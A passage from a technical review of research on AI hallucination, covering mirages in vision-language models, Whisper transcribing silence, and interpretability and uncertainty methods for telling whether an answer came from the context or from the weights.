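Ahmed and colleagues train the model in two stages. The first adjusts the part that passes image information to the language part, so that the activations for a question match those for its own image better than those for other images. The second trains the language part on 3,000 questions, each in four versions. The target is the correct answer for the version with the right image and a refusal for the other three.

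They applied this to ten models, some of them several times with different random starting points, for a total of 15 runs. Before training, the models gave mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the black and wrong images. After training, they did so for 2.9% to 18.1%. All these rates are probably too high, because in a sample of answers that people also labelled, the judge's labels gave a rate of 39.0% and the human labels gave 24.6%.

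In further experiments, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate depended on which examples it was trained on. Training only on questions with the right image raised the rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding black images cut the rate on those images to zero but left it at 91.6% for both kinds of wrong image. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images still left the overall rate at 77.3%. Training on all four versions lowered it to 6.1%.

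These results fit the second proposition, that models give mirages for inputs that training never covered. They are weaker evidence for the first. In a preliminary study, Ahmed and colleagues tried the contrast between images that follows most directly from the theory, and mirages stayed near their original level. They used a simpler contrast for the first stage, which on its own raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%.

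Trained models also wrongly refuse some questions about the right image. False refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% over the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, refused 44.3% of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Instructing the original Qwen model to decline when the image didn't support the question reduced mirages to 7.0% but caused 38.0% false refusals.

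The models also did not clearly get better at reading images. The Qwen model mainly learned when to refuse, and its score on HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the image, was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after.

### Speech recognisers and silence

Silence is a convenient input for this kind of test because the correct transcript is empty. Any words a speech recogniser writes in response must come largely from its weights, since nobody said them. Most of the research concerns Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI. One part of Whisper turns sound into activations, and another, which works like a language model, turns the activations into text.

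*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or suggested false authority. Invented text was more common for speakers who paused for longer.

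In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech or music. The model produced text for 40.3% of them. A quarter of these transcripts were "Thank you" and another tenth were "thanks for watching". Whisper probably learned such phrases from video subtitles.

They also cut or extended 200 recordings to different lengths. Whisper produced text for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the 30-second versions. This text usually differed from the text for the original recording. The sound therefore had limited influence on the wording, though animal noises often led to words such as "woof". A transcript like that is wrong, but its content is at least partly input-driven.

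Zolkepli found higher rates for the same version of Whisper. It produced words for 61.9% of clips with only quiet background noise (there were only 42 of these), 97.0% of music clips and 89.9% of clips with other sounds. If a lone full stop counts as output, every rate is 100%. It is hard to say why the rates differ so much between the two studies, because they used different recordings, and Barański and colleagues set the language to English whereas Zolkepli let Whisper detect it. Newer recognisers have the same fault. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of a set of noise recordings.

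The likely cause resembles the one that Ahmed and colleagues propose for missing images. Speech training sets usually consist of clips cut to the spoken parts, so they rarely include silent clips with empty transcripts. Zolkepli searched several datasets for clips that produced obvious hallucinations and found a rate of 0.41% in GigaSpeech, whose podcasts and videos are cut in this way, and 54.70% in AudioSet, which contains uncut sound from YouTube.

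Training on clips without speech reduces the problem, but it can also make a recogniser miss real speech. A version of Whisper adapted to Malay and trained on such clips wrote words for only 16.7% of the quiet clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of a set of spoken phrases, while large-v3 recovered 69.8%. Zolkepli therefore combined non-speech clips with synthetic recordings of the stock phrases, so that the model had to transcribe "thanks for watching" when it was in the recording and write nothing when it wasn't. The best resulting model wrote words for 2.4% of the quiet clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without voices.

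Another option is to leave Whisper unchanged and remove the silence first. Barański and colleagues added other sounds before and after short spoken sentences, which raised Whisper's word error rate to 104.8%. The rate can exceed 100% because it includes added words. Using a separate program to cut out everything except speech lowered it to 8.0%, and also deleting known stock phrases from the transcript lowered it to 6.5%. Other methods change Whisper itself. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjusted its activations while it ran, which reduced hallucinations on non-speech recordings from 86.9% to 27.3%.

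### Concepts in pure noise

Whisper's stock phrases show how the weights influence its output. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar influence inside a network. They gave CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, 1.3 million images of random noise and recorded its activations at each layer.

To interpret the activations, they used a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small additional network that learns to approximate each list of activations x as

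x ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b

where the dᵢ are directions from a large dictionary, fᵢ(x) is the strength of each direction, b is a constant, and most of the strengths are zero. In earlier work, single directions often corresponded to recognisable concepts, such as a kind of animal.

The autoencoder learned its directions only from noise. The experimenters then measured how strongly each direction responded to 50,000 ordinary photographs. For many directions, the 16 photographs with the strongest response had closely related labels. Some directions also affected the network's decisions. When the experimenters added one of these to the activations for 32 unrelated photographs, CLIP assigned all of them to the matching concept.

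The noise contained no objects, so this structure can't have come from the content of the images. The experiment shows that activations from noise vary along directions that also distinguish real photographs, but it doesn't show that CLIP recognised a dog in the noise. Running the same procedure on an untrained network would help show how much of the structure is due to training. The main experiments don't include that comparison.

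In a second experiment, Suresh and colleagues scrambled ordinary inputs and counted the active concepts using autoencoders trained on ordinary data. Shuffling small patches of photographs activated up to 38 more concepts on average, and shuffling a text word by word activated up to 81 more in a small language model. They take this as evidence that a network imposes more structure as its input becomes less coherent. The autoencoder may instead need more directions to describe activations unlike those in its training data.

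They also tested ordinary text by having a language model, Gemma 2B-IT, summarise 1,006 articles. A second model scored how far each summary departed from its article, with 1 being the worst score. The concepts active while Gemma read an article predicted with 73% accuracy whether its summary would score above or below the median. For the worst quarter of the summaries, switching off ten of these concepts lowered the average score from 0.91 to 0.72. Some of that drop might have occurred anyway, since summaries chosen for very bad scores tend to improve on a second attempt. Switching off ten random concepts would be a useful comparison.

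### The problem of unfamiliar inputs

An absent or meaningless input is unfamiliar to the network, so these tests may not show how it behaves in ordinary use. Kang and colleagues found that networks drift towards a constant answer as their inputs become less like the training data. A model could therefore rely on its weights when given a black image but base its output closely on the input when given a normal photograph.

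Abbas and colleagues' tests with edited documents show that this concern is real. The model usually followed the edited passage, even when it could have given the original answer without the passage. A model's ability to answer without an input is therefore poor evidence that it ignores the input when it is there. By the same reasoning, a mirage-score of 75% doesn't mean that the model ignored the image in 75% of its correct answers.

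Ahmed and colleagues' experiments also show that a model can get worse on missing images without getting worse on real ones. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with the right image, its mirage rate on black images rose from 72.4% to 100%, but its accuracy with the right image also rose, from 49.0% to 56.2%. Part of the accuracy gain may come from learning the expected form of the answers.

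Using a wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray, avoids some of the difficulty because that kind of image is familiar. The original Qwen model gave mirages for 37.5% of these, so an unfamiliar-looking image can't be the only cause. But the pairing of question and image is still unusual, because training questions are normally about the image that comes with them. Swapping a yellow banana for a blue one avoids this problem, because the question still fits the image.

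The tests are still relevant when the input really is missing, as when an upload fails, software drops an attachment, or a speaker pauses. A test with a realistic prompt then measures the risk directly. Koenecke and colleagues didn't need artificial silence to find invented sentences in Whisper's transcripts, because the speakers' own pauses were long enough.

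## Reading and recall inside the network

Removing or replacing an input changes the conditions under which a network operates. Researchers who can read a model's activations can instead leave the input unchanged and look for the components that carry an answer from the context or from the weights.

### One question through a transformer

Suppose a prompt consists of the false statement "The capital of Poland is London" and the question "What is the capital of Poland?" Most language models could get "London" from the prompt or "Warsaw" from their weights.

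At every layer of a transformer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a *feed-forward layer* then transforms each token's activations separately. Both add their results to the token's existing activations, and this running total is the *residual stream*. Each word in the model's vocabulary has a fixed list of numbers u. After the last layer, the model computes the dot product u · h for every word, where h is the total at the final position. This product is the word's *logit*, and a higher logit means a more probable word.

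Because h is a sum of contributions oᵢ from many components, the lead of "London" over "Warsaw" is a sum too, if we leave out a rescaling step at the end:

(u_London − u_Warsaw) · h = Σᵢ (u_London − u_Warsaw) · oᵢ

In an invented example, a head that copies "London" contributes +4, a head that supplies "Warsaw" contributes −2.5, and a feed-forward layer contributes −1. The contributions sum to +0.5, so the model gives "London" about 1.6 times the probability of "Warsaw".

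To read the answer from the context, an attention head at the final position attends to "London" and adds activations that raise that word's logit. Recall takes at least two steps. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) builds on earlier findings that feed-forward layers store facts from training and that attention heads extract the required fact from the activations of an earlier word, here "Poland". Both processes use attention heads, but recall also needs feed-forward layers that store the fact.

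### Memory heads and in-context heads

Yu and colleagues examined whether individual heads favour one source over the other. They paired every country with the wrong capitals, which gave nearly 63,000 prompts like the Polish one, and tested models with up to 2.8 billion weights. They used the sum above to compare the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b on 200 of the prompts. One head in layer 15, which they called a *memory head*, consistently favoured the remembered capital, and one in layer 19, which they called an *in-context head*, favoured the capital in the prompt.

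They then multiplied the information that a head passes on by a factor α. With α = −0.7 in the memory head, the model gave the city in the prompt 88% of the time and the remembered one 4%. Because the factor was negative, the head lowered the logit of "Warsaw" instead of raising it, whereas a factor of zero would have switched the head off. The experiment shows that changing one head is enough to change the answer, but not that this head normally decides it.

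Making the model give the remembered answer was harder, and the method didn't always work on other tasks. Yu and colleagues examined the memory head's weights and found that it specifically promotes geographical information, so it may be a head for places more than for memory in general.

The model was also more likely to give its remembered capital when the country appeared often in the training text. It was less likely to answer with the city in the prompt if that city was common in the training text. Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, starting with the most common countries.

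### Circuits for reading and recall

A *circuit* is a set of components that together produce a certain behaviour. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, looked for one circuit that reads answers from the context and another that recalls them. They took 1,000 factual questions, each with a context, and altered the contexts in two ways. For reading, they replaced the answer with a similar one, so that the text placed the Space Needle in New York, and a model that answers "New York" must have read it there. For recall, they replaced the answer with something meaningless, such as a dash, so a model that still answers "Seattle" must have recalled it.

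They found the components by *activation patching*. This method runs the model on the normal prompt, runs it again on a prompt about an unrelated subject, and copies one component's activations from the second run into the first. If the original answer becomes less probable, the component helped produce it.

In the three models examined most closely, patching about ten heads was enough to remove nearly all the probability of an answer read from the context. Doing the same for remembered answers took more than 30 heads, and the feed-forward layers mattered much more. The two circuits had few components in common. Llama-3-8B was a partial exception, because its last feed-forward layer also had a large effect on answers from the context.

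Basu and colleagues could also switch the source of an answer. On prompts where a model had answered from memory, they increased the attention that the reading circuit paid to the replaced word, and 92% of the answers then came from the context. Replacing the activations of the main feed-forward layers for recall with their averages had the same effect in 68% of cases. These results are stronger evidence than the activations alone, because changing the components also changed the source. However, the context gave a dash as the location of the Space Needle, and the recall circuit may look different when the context gives a plausible alternative to "Seattle", such as "New York".

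### A direction for reliance on context

If separate components read and recall, something has to determine which answer the model outputs. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, found that a single direction in the activations can do this. They wrote prompts containing a false context, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on these prompts until it reliably followed both instructions.

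Next they took pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction and copied attention outputs at the final position from one run into the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. But the answer from the context had a low probability until after layer 24. Apparently the earlier layers encode which source to use, and later layers retrieve the answer.

They then looked for a direction d, a list of numbers with length 1, along which layer 16 might store this choice. They trained d so that swapping the activations' component along d between the two runs also swapped the answers. Once they had d, they could set the component to any value c:

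h̃ = h − (d · h)d + c d

If h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), setting c = −6 changes only the first number, giving (−6, 4). In the real model, c = 6 favours the context and c = −6 favours memory.

With the instruction removed from the prompt, setting c produced both correct answers, one for each source, in 83% of the test pairs, compared with 95% for written instructions. The same direction scored 73% in the original instruction-following model, which had never been trained on the task, well above the score for written instructions in that model. In the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, it scored 0% unless the prompt included examples of the task. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. Control was generally better when the model could copy the answer from the context than when it had to use the context in a calculation.

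Minder and colleagues chose d because it changed the trained model's answers, so its success in that model is not very surprising. The transfer to the original model is more informative because it suggests that d existed before the extra training. Models that were better at the task also had more distinct values along d for the two instructions (correlation 0.91). But those prompts stated which source to use, and ordinary questions rarely do. The value along d may therefore not reliably indicate where an ordinary answer came from, even if changing it is a good way to control which source the model uses.

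### Named and pictured entities

Vision-language models can face the same conflict when a question refers to something in a picture. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models a false text, such as one saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and asked where the tower is. The question either named the tower or referred to it in a photograph. They kept only cases where the model could identify the subject and recall the true fact without the false text. The table gives the percentage of remembered answers for two kinds of question.

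| Model | Country of a building, named | Country, pictured | Artist of a work, named | Artist, pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.2 | 83.0 | 5.6 | 37.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.6 | 2.9 | 13.1 | 6.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 88.8 | 98.9 | 25.9 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.8 | 34.8 | 4.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35.2 | 55.5 | 14.5 | 24.5 |

Most models gave the remembered answer more often for pictures than for typed names. A user who photographs a building may therefore get an outdated fact even though the system has retrieved the correct text, whereas typing the building's name might have produced the new fact. The gap varied greatly, and for questions about birth years it was close to zero in most models. Gemma-3-27B had only a very small gap for occupations and none for other kinds of question. Size alone doesn't explain this, since the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B still had a gap.

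Paraselli and colleagues traced the difference in the smaller model of each family, using three kinds of question with large gaps. They measured a model's preference for the remembered answer as log P(remembered) − log P(context).

In the first test, switching off the feed-forward layers at the tokens for the name or picture, five layers at a time, moved the preference towards the context much more for pictures than for names. The feed-forward layers were therefore contributing much more of the remembered fact when the tower was pictured than when it was named.

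Either these layers always contribute less for names, or the false text suppresses them. To find out which, the experimenters blocked the name's tokens from attending to the text. The preference then shifted strongly towards the remembered answer. When they repeated this with the feed-forward outputs reset to their values from the normal run, most of the shift disappeared. So for names, attention to the text normally suppresses recall in the feed-forward layers. Blocking attention in the same way had little effect for pictures.

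Paraselli and colleagues' explanation is that the model needs several layers to recognise a picture. By the time its activations match those for the written name, the early feed-forward layers have already added the remembered fact. To test this, they copied the picture's activations from a late layer back into the first, so that the model started with a picture it had already recognised. Remembered answers fell nearly to the level seen with names.

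The explanation also predicted that replacing the subject's name in the false text with a photograph and the phrase "the entity pictured" should increase remembered answers to a question that uses the name. This happened in all three models. A question that used the same photograph got fewer remembered answers, but this effect was weaker with a different photograph of the same subject. Suppression apparently requires a close match between the subject's activations in the text and in the question.

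Asking the models to reason step by step didn't remove the gap. In Ministral-3-8B it reduced remembered answers by about 29 percentage points for both names and pictures, which left the gap almost unchanged. In Gemma-3-12B the gap narrowed by 11 points, mainly because the model gave more remembered answers for names.

### Scores from attention and activations

Changing components one at a time requires many runs, so several methods try to estimate reliance on the context from the activations of a normal run. *Lookback Lens*, which Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares a head's attention to the context with its attention to the words that the model has already written:

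lookback ratio = A_context / (A_context + A_own)

An attention head's ratio is its average attention per context token, divided by the sum of that average and its average attention per token the model has generated. If a head gives context tokens an average weight of 0.003 and the model's own tokens 0.001, its ratio is 0.75. A linear classifier combines the ratios of all heads to detect hallucinations, here meaning content that the context does not support.

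Attention shows where a head gets its information, but later layers may not use that information. Basu and colleagues built *AttnAttrib*, a method that uses one head from the reading circuit to identify the sentence an answer came from. It did better than asking the model for its source. But when the model answered from memory, the same head still attended strongly to the altered word in the context.

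The lookback ratio can also be low when an output depends on the document. If a model copies a person's birth year from the document into its reply and then uses it to work out their age, heads that attend to the copied year have a low ratio. A classifier trained on many heads may learn to allow for some of these cases, but the ratio itself doesn't distinguish them.

*ReDeEP*, which Zhongxiang Sun and colleagues also introduced in 2024, adds a measure of recall. One score compares the activations for a new token with those of the context tokens that certain heads attend to most. The other measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the prediction of the next token. A hallucination is more likely when the first score is low and the second is high. The second score is only an indirect sign of recall, because a feed-forward layer can change a prediction for other reasons. For example, Basu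 and colleagues found that the last feed-forward layer in Llama-3-8B matters even for answers read from the context.

Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *HIDE and Seek*, measure the statistical dependence between a model's activations for the input and for the output. Their method, *HIDE*, selects up to 20 keywords from each and takes their activations at a middle layer. It computes the similarity of every two input keywords, exp(−γ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²), where γ is a constant, and does the same for the output keywords. These similarities form two tables, K and L. A standard estimate of dependence is

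Tr(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

where n is the number of keywords on each side, H subtracts the averages and Tr adds up the diagonal. The result is high if keywords i and j tend to be similar in the output whenever keywords i and j are similar in the input. HIDE uses a modified version that also works for very short texts, and treats a low score as a sign of hallucination.

This kind of estimate assumes that the i-th input keyword belongs with the i-th output keyword. HIDE selects the two lists separately, so it's unclear what the pairing means. With two keywords on each side, for example, the modified score is kl/4, where k is the similarity of the two input keywords and l is that of the two output keywords. This doesn't compare the input with the output. With one keyword the score is always zero, so HIDE would flag a one-token answer at any positive threshold, wherever the answer came from.

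The score may still be useful for longer texts. With Llama-3-8B, HIDE's scores ranked a random acceptable answer above a random hallucinated one between 66% and 79% of the time, depending on the dataset. But Chatterjee and colleagues count an answer as sound if it is based on either the context or the model's parametric knowledge, so HIDE isn't designed to distinguish between these sources, even though it measures a relation between input and output.

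### Probes for the source

A more direct approach is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the source from the activations. Researchers use the same technique with different labels to look for signs that a statement is true. A linear probe computes

p(from the weights) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is a list of activations, σ turns any number into a probability, and training sets w and b.

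The main difficulty is getting correct labels. Brink and colleagues solved this for a limited set of cases with *AttriWiki*, which has about 25,000 examples for each of three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They took names from Wikipedia passages and used three prompts to test whether the model could produce each name without the passage. If the model succeeded on any prompt, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it failed on all three, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. Each prompt ended with a sentence for the model to complete.

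The best probes reached 0.96 *macro-F1*, a measure of accuracy that gives both sources equal weight. Classifiers given only the text of the prompts scored 0.65 to 0.67. The wording therefore gives some clue to the source, partly because facts about countries are more likely to be familiar, but the activations contain much more information about it.

The activations could still be recording something other than the source. In AttriWiki, the answer is in the prompt whenever the model reads it and absent whenever the model recalls it. A probe might simply detect that the word the model is about to write has already appeared. Three further tests bear on this:

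| Test | Result | Expected if the probe detects a repeated word |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer, and the passage is irrelevant | 92% classified as recall | Recall |
| The model knows the answer, and the passage also gives it | 87.1% classified as reading | Reading |
| The answer appears word for word in an unrelated passage | 0.724 for a linear probe, 0.541 for a more complex one | Reading, which would be wrong |

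The first result rules out a probe that reacts merely to the presence of a passage, and the second rules out one that only detects whether the model knows the fact. The third test matters most because neither result rules out a probe that detects repeated words. On that test, the linear probe did clearly better than chance (0.5) but much worse than on AttriWiki, and the complex probe nearly failed. Part of the 0.96 score therefore probably comes from repetition. Brink and colleagues didn't check that every passage in the third test was unrelated, so some of the labels may be wrong.

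The linear probe also worked on prompts in which the context contradicted the model's knowledge, scoring between 0.77 and 0.81. It outperformed an earlier probe trained on such conflicts, even though its own training data contained none.

If only one source was reliable, the model made more errors when it used the other. Answers that the probe attributed to an irrelevant passage were wrong up to about 70% more often than answers it attributed to memory. When the model needed the passage, answers attributed to memory were wrong about 30% more often. Many answers attributed to the right source were also wrong.

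### Probes for mirages

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect mirages while the image was present. They asked vision-language models the same questions with and without the image. They labelled the reply given with the image "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage" if the model said without the image that it couldn't answer.

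They also asked GPT-4o-mini to rephrase each question four times. Sometimes the label changed with the wording, so two replies about the same image and nearly the same question had different labels. These pairs make it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising topics. The table gives the percentage accuracy of probes on the residual stream over three benchmarks combined. The text classifier is a naive Bayes model trained on the replies.

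| Model | Training data | Linear probe | Text classifier | Probe on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | Matched pairs | 72.2 | 64.9 | 91.8 |
| Ovis2.5-2B | All examples | 71.4 | 75.7 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3-32B-VL | Matched pairs | 61.2 | 52.2 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-32B-VL | All examples | 59.0 | 72.8 | 84.4 |

On matched pairs, the linear probe beat the text classifier by seven to nine points, so wording probably doesn't explain everything the probe detected. On all examples, the text classifier did better, so the probe's accuracy there could come entirely from the text.

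The results in the last column look much stronger. These probes use the difference between the activations with and without the image, but their labels depend on how the model replies without it, so the probes may be detecting a refusal in the run without the image. That could help sort replies, but it provides little evidence about how the model used an image when one was present.

The labels for all the probes have a similar problem. A reply can count as mirage-like even if a different image would have changed it, because the label depends on what the model does without any image.

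Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages come in two kinds. In a *textual bias*, the model goes directly from the question to a likely answer. In a *spurious image*, the model has no picture but forms activations like those a picture would produce, and answers from them. Cleaning up the wording of training questions might reduce the first kind but not the second. The distinction would also help test Ahmed and colleagues' proposal that models without an image average over likely images.

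The evidence for two kinds of mirage is indirect. Matched-pair probes worked best on VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark, where mirages might mostly involve spurious images. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the mirage-like examples there as needing the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. But it also classified 99% of VQA-RAD's non-mirage examples this way, so the high rate reflects the benchmark as a whole more than its mirages.

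Ben-Levi and colleagues also measured how much the question helps a model. They took the log-probability of the correct answer given the question and subtracted its log-probability given only "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the average was −0.41 on VQA-RAD, 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA. The VQA-RAD questions therefore made the correct answers less probable on average. This fits the idea that mirages on VQA-RAD need something besides the text, but it doesn't show that they need an internal picture.

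One of their own tests also gave evidence against a simple division between two kinds of mirage. If mixing the two kinds had made the probes less accurate, training on only one kind should have improved accuracy. They trained separate probes on questions that seemed to need the image and questions that didn't, and accuracy stayed at about 60%. They explain that a model may be able to answer a question from the text even when a person can't. They present the two kinds as a hypothesis and say that only interventions could confirm it.

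### From decodable to used

A probe shows that information is *decodable* from the activations, meaning that a classifier can extract it, but the network may not use that information. Suppose a network has two activations, one that records whether the prompt contains a passage and another that determines the answer. A probe on the first could detect the passage perfectly, but changing that activation would not change the answer.

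If the activations feed directly into the output, there is a simple condition for use. Moving h by an amount δ along a probe's direction w changes a word's logit by

u · (h + δw) − u · h = δ(u · w)

If u · w is zero for every word, the direction has no effect on the output, however accurate the probe is. In earlier layers, the effect also depends on the layers that follow, so researchers have to change the activations and run the rest of the network to measure it.

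Minder and colleagues changed activations along d, but neither Brink and colleagues nor Ben-Levi and colleagues changed any activations, so their results show only that the labels can be decoded. In Llama-3.1-8B, Brink and colleagues' linear probe relied most on layer 16 when the model began its answer, and Minder and colleagues also found their direction in layer 16, so the two directions may be related. Moving the activations along the probe's direction would show whether doing so also changes the source of the answer.

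Interventions have a problem similar to that of black images and random noise. Reversing a head or setting an activation to −6 can put the network into a state that it seldom or never reaches by itself, so the answer may change through a mechanism that plays little part in normal use. Copying activations between two ordinary prompts is less artificial, and the evidence is more convincing still when several interventions support the same explanation, as in Paraselli and colleagues' work on pictures.

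When the passage and the weights give the same answer, the output is overdetermined, and even a good intervention may not show which source the model used. If a passage correctly states that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, switching from reading to recall leaves the answer the same. Brink and colleagues' probe classified 87.1% of such answers as reading, but there are no independent labels to check this against. Abbas and colleagues' edited passages allow a rough comparison. When the answer was already in one model's weights, the model still followed the edited passage 87% of the time, but the edits created a conflict that the original passages didn't contain.

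Summing logit contributions gives reading and recall each a share even when both support the same word, but those shares describe only the normal run and may not predict what would happen without the passage. Suppose reading contributes 3 to the logit of "Warsaw" and recall contributes 1, so reading accounts for three quarters of the total. If attention to the passage had been suppressing recall, removing the passage could raise recall's contribution to 3. The logit would then fall only from 4 to 3, which suggests that the passage hardly mattered, even though reading supplied most of the logit in the normal run. Paraselli and colleagues found this kind of suppression with passages that contradicted the model's memory, but their experiments don't show whether it also occurs when the passage and memory agree.

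## Detectors based on uncertainty and truthfulness

Most hallucination detectors estimate whether the model is uncertain, whether its answer is false, or whether a document supports the answer, not where the answer came from. These estimates can be useful, but a high score is easy to mistake for evidence that the model made something up from its weights.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, wanted to detect *confabulations*, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random draw could have given a different answer. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Their measure, *semantic entropy*, is high when repeated answers to the same question differ in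 meaning.

The program first samples several answers to the same question, usually ten, by picking tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. It then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" do, and another language model judges whether this is the case. Finally, the program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals so that they sum to one, and computes the entropy over the groups c:

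SE = −Σ_c P(c) log P(c)

If the token probabilities are hidden, the program can use each group's share of the sampled answers as P(c).

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and seven of the ten answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Ten answers get the maximum score, log 10 or 2.30 nats, when no two have the same meaning. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings of "Canberra" would also score 2.30.

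If all ten answers mean Sydney, there is only one group, with P(c) = 1, so the entropy is −1 × log 1 = 0. Ten correct answers would have the same score. The 0.80 would also stay the same if seven answers meant Sydney and two meant Canberra, because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion weights on five sets of questions. They measured performance by *AUROC*, here the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping by meaning and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer is true. Semantic entropy probably does better on confabulations alone, because the wrong answers included consistent errors, which it isn't designed to find.

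Grouping can also cause false alarms. When a model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the program put the two answers in different groups and treated the model as uncertain.

### Self-consistency and repeated errors

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, applies a similar idea to longer texts. As *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, the method generates a main response with greedy decoding and randomly samples several others. It then compares each sentence of the main response with every sampled response, for instance by estimating the probability that the sampled response contradicts the sentence. If the responses give different birthplaces for the subject of a biography, the sentence stating the birthplace gets a high score.

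Both methods miss errors that a model repeats. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave ten identical responses for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error *self-consistent* if the greedy answer and 15 randomly sampled ones all have the same wrong meaning. Tan and colleagues found that larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Checking for disagreement may therefore miss a larger share of the errors that better models make.

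Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent ones. The low AUROC on self-consistent errors follows almost directly from their definition, since errors selected for having no disagreement can hardly have higher entropy than correct answers.

One remedy is to train the model so that its errors vary more. Li, Dai and Li fine-tuned three models on several wordings of each correct answer, and also trained them to prefer varied sets of answers to repetitive ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy on trivia questions from 0.73 to 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning without the extra wordings raised it to 0.80, so training for variety accounts for only part of the gain. With Llama-3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning made no difference on the same questions, but training for variety raised the AUROC from 0.78 to as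 much as 0.82.

### Probes for correctness

A *truthfulness probe* has the same form as the source probes in the previous section, but its training labels are "correct" and "incorrect". An early example is SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. Such a probe needs only one answer, so it can still work when the model gives the same answer every time.

Tan and colleagues' probes scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on self-consistent errors when trained and tested on the same kind of question, which is well above chance but below the 0.86 to 0.96 for inconsistent errors. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026), which calls self-consistent errors stubborn hallucinations, argues that methods based on a static snapshot of the activations fail fundamentally on them. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that this claim is too strong.

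They also ran the same question and answer through a second language model and added a probe on its activations. The combined score rose to between 0.81 and 0.93. A second model can help because models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases.

In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) used gradients instead of activations. For each question, they computed how the weights would have to change to make a fixed reply, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", more probable. They compared the direction of this change in each layer with the average directions for questions the model had answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer. A small network then predicted the outcome from these similarities. Across four sets of questions and eleven models with 1 to 12 billion weights,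 the AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect answers ranged from 0.78 to 0.86. The AUROC for predicting whether a model would answer at all was 0.97 or higher.

These are good results for a method that doesn't need repeated sampling. But the gradients come from the question and the fixed reply, not from the model's actual answer. The method therefore predicts whether the model is likely to get a question right, and would give the same score to true and false answers to the same question.

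### Errors that follow real associations

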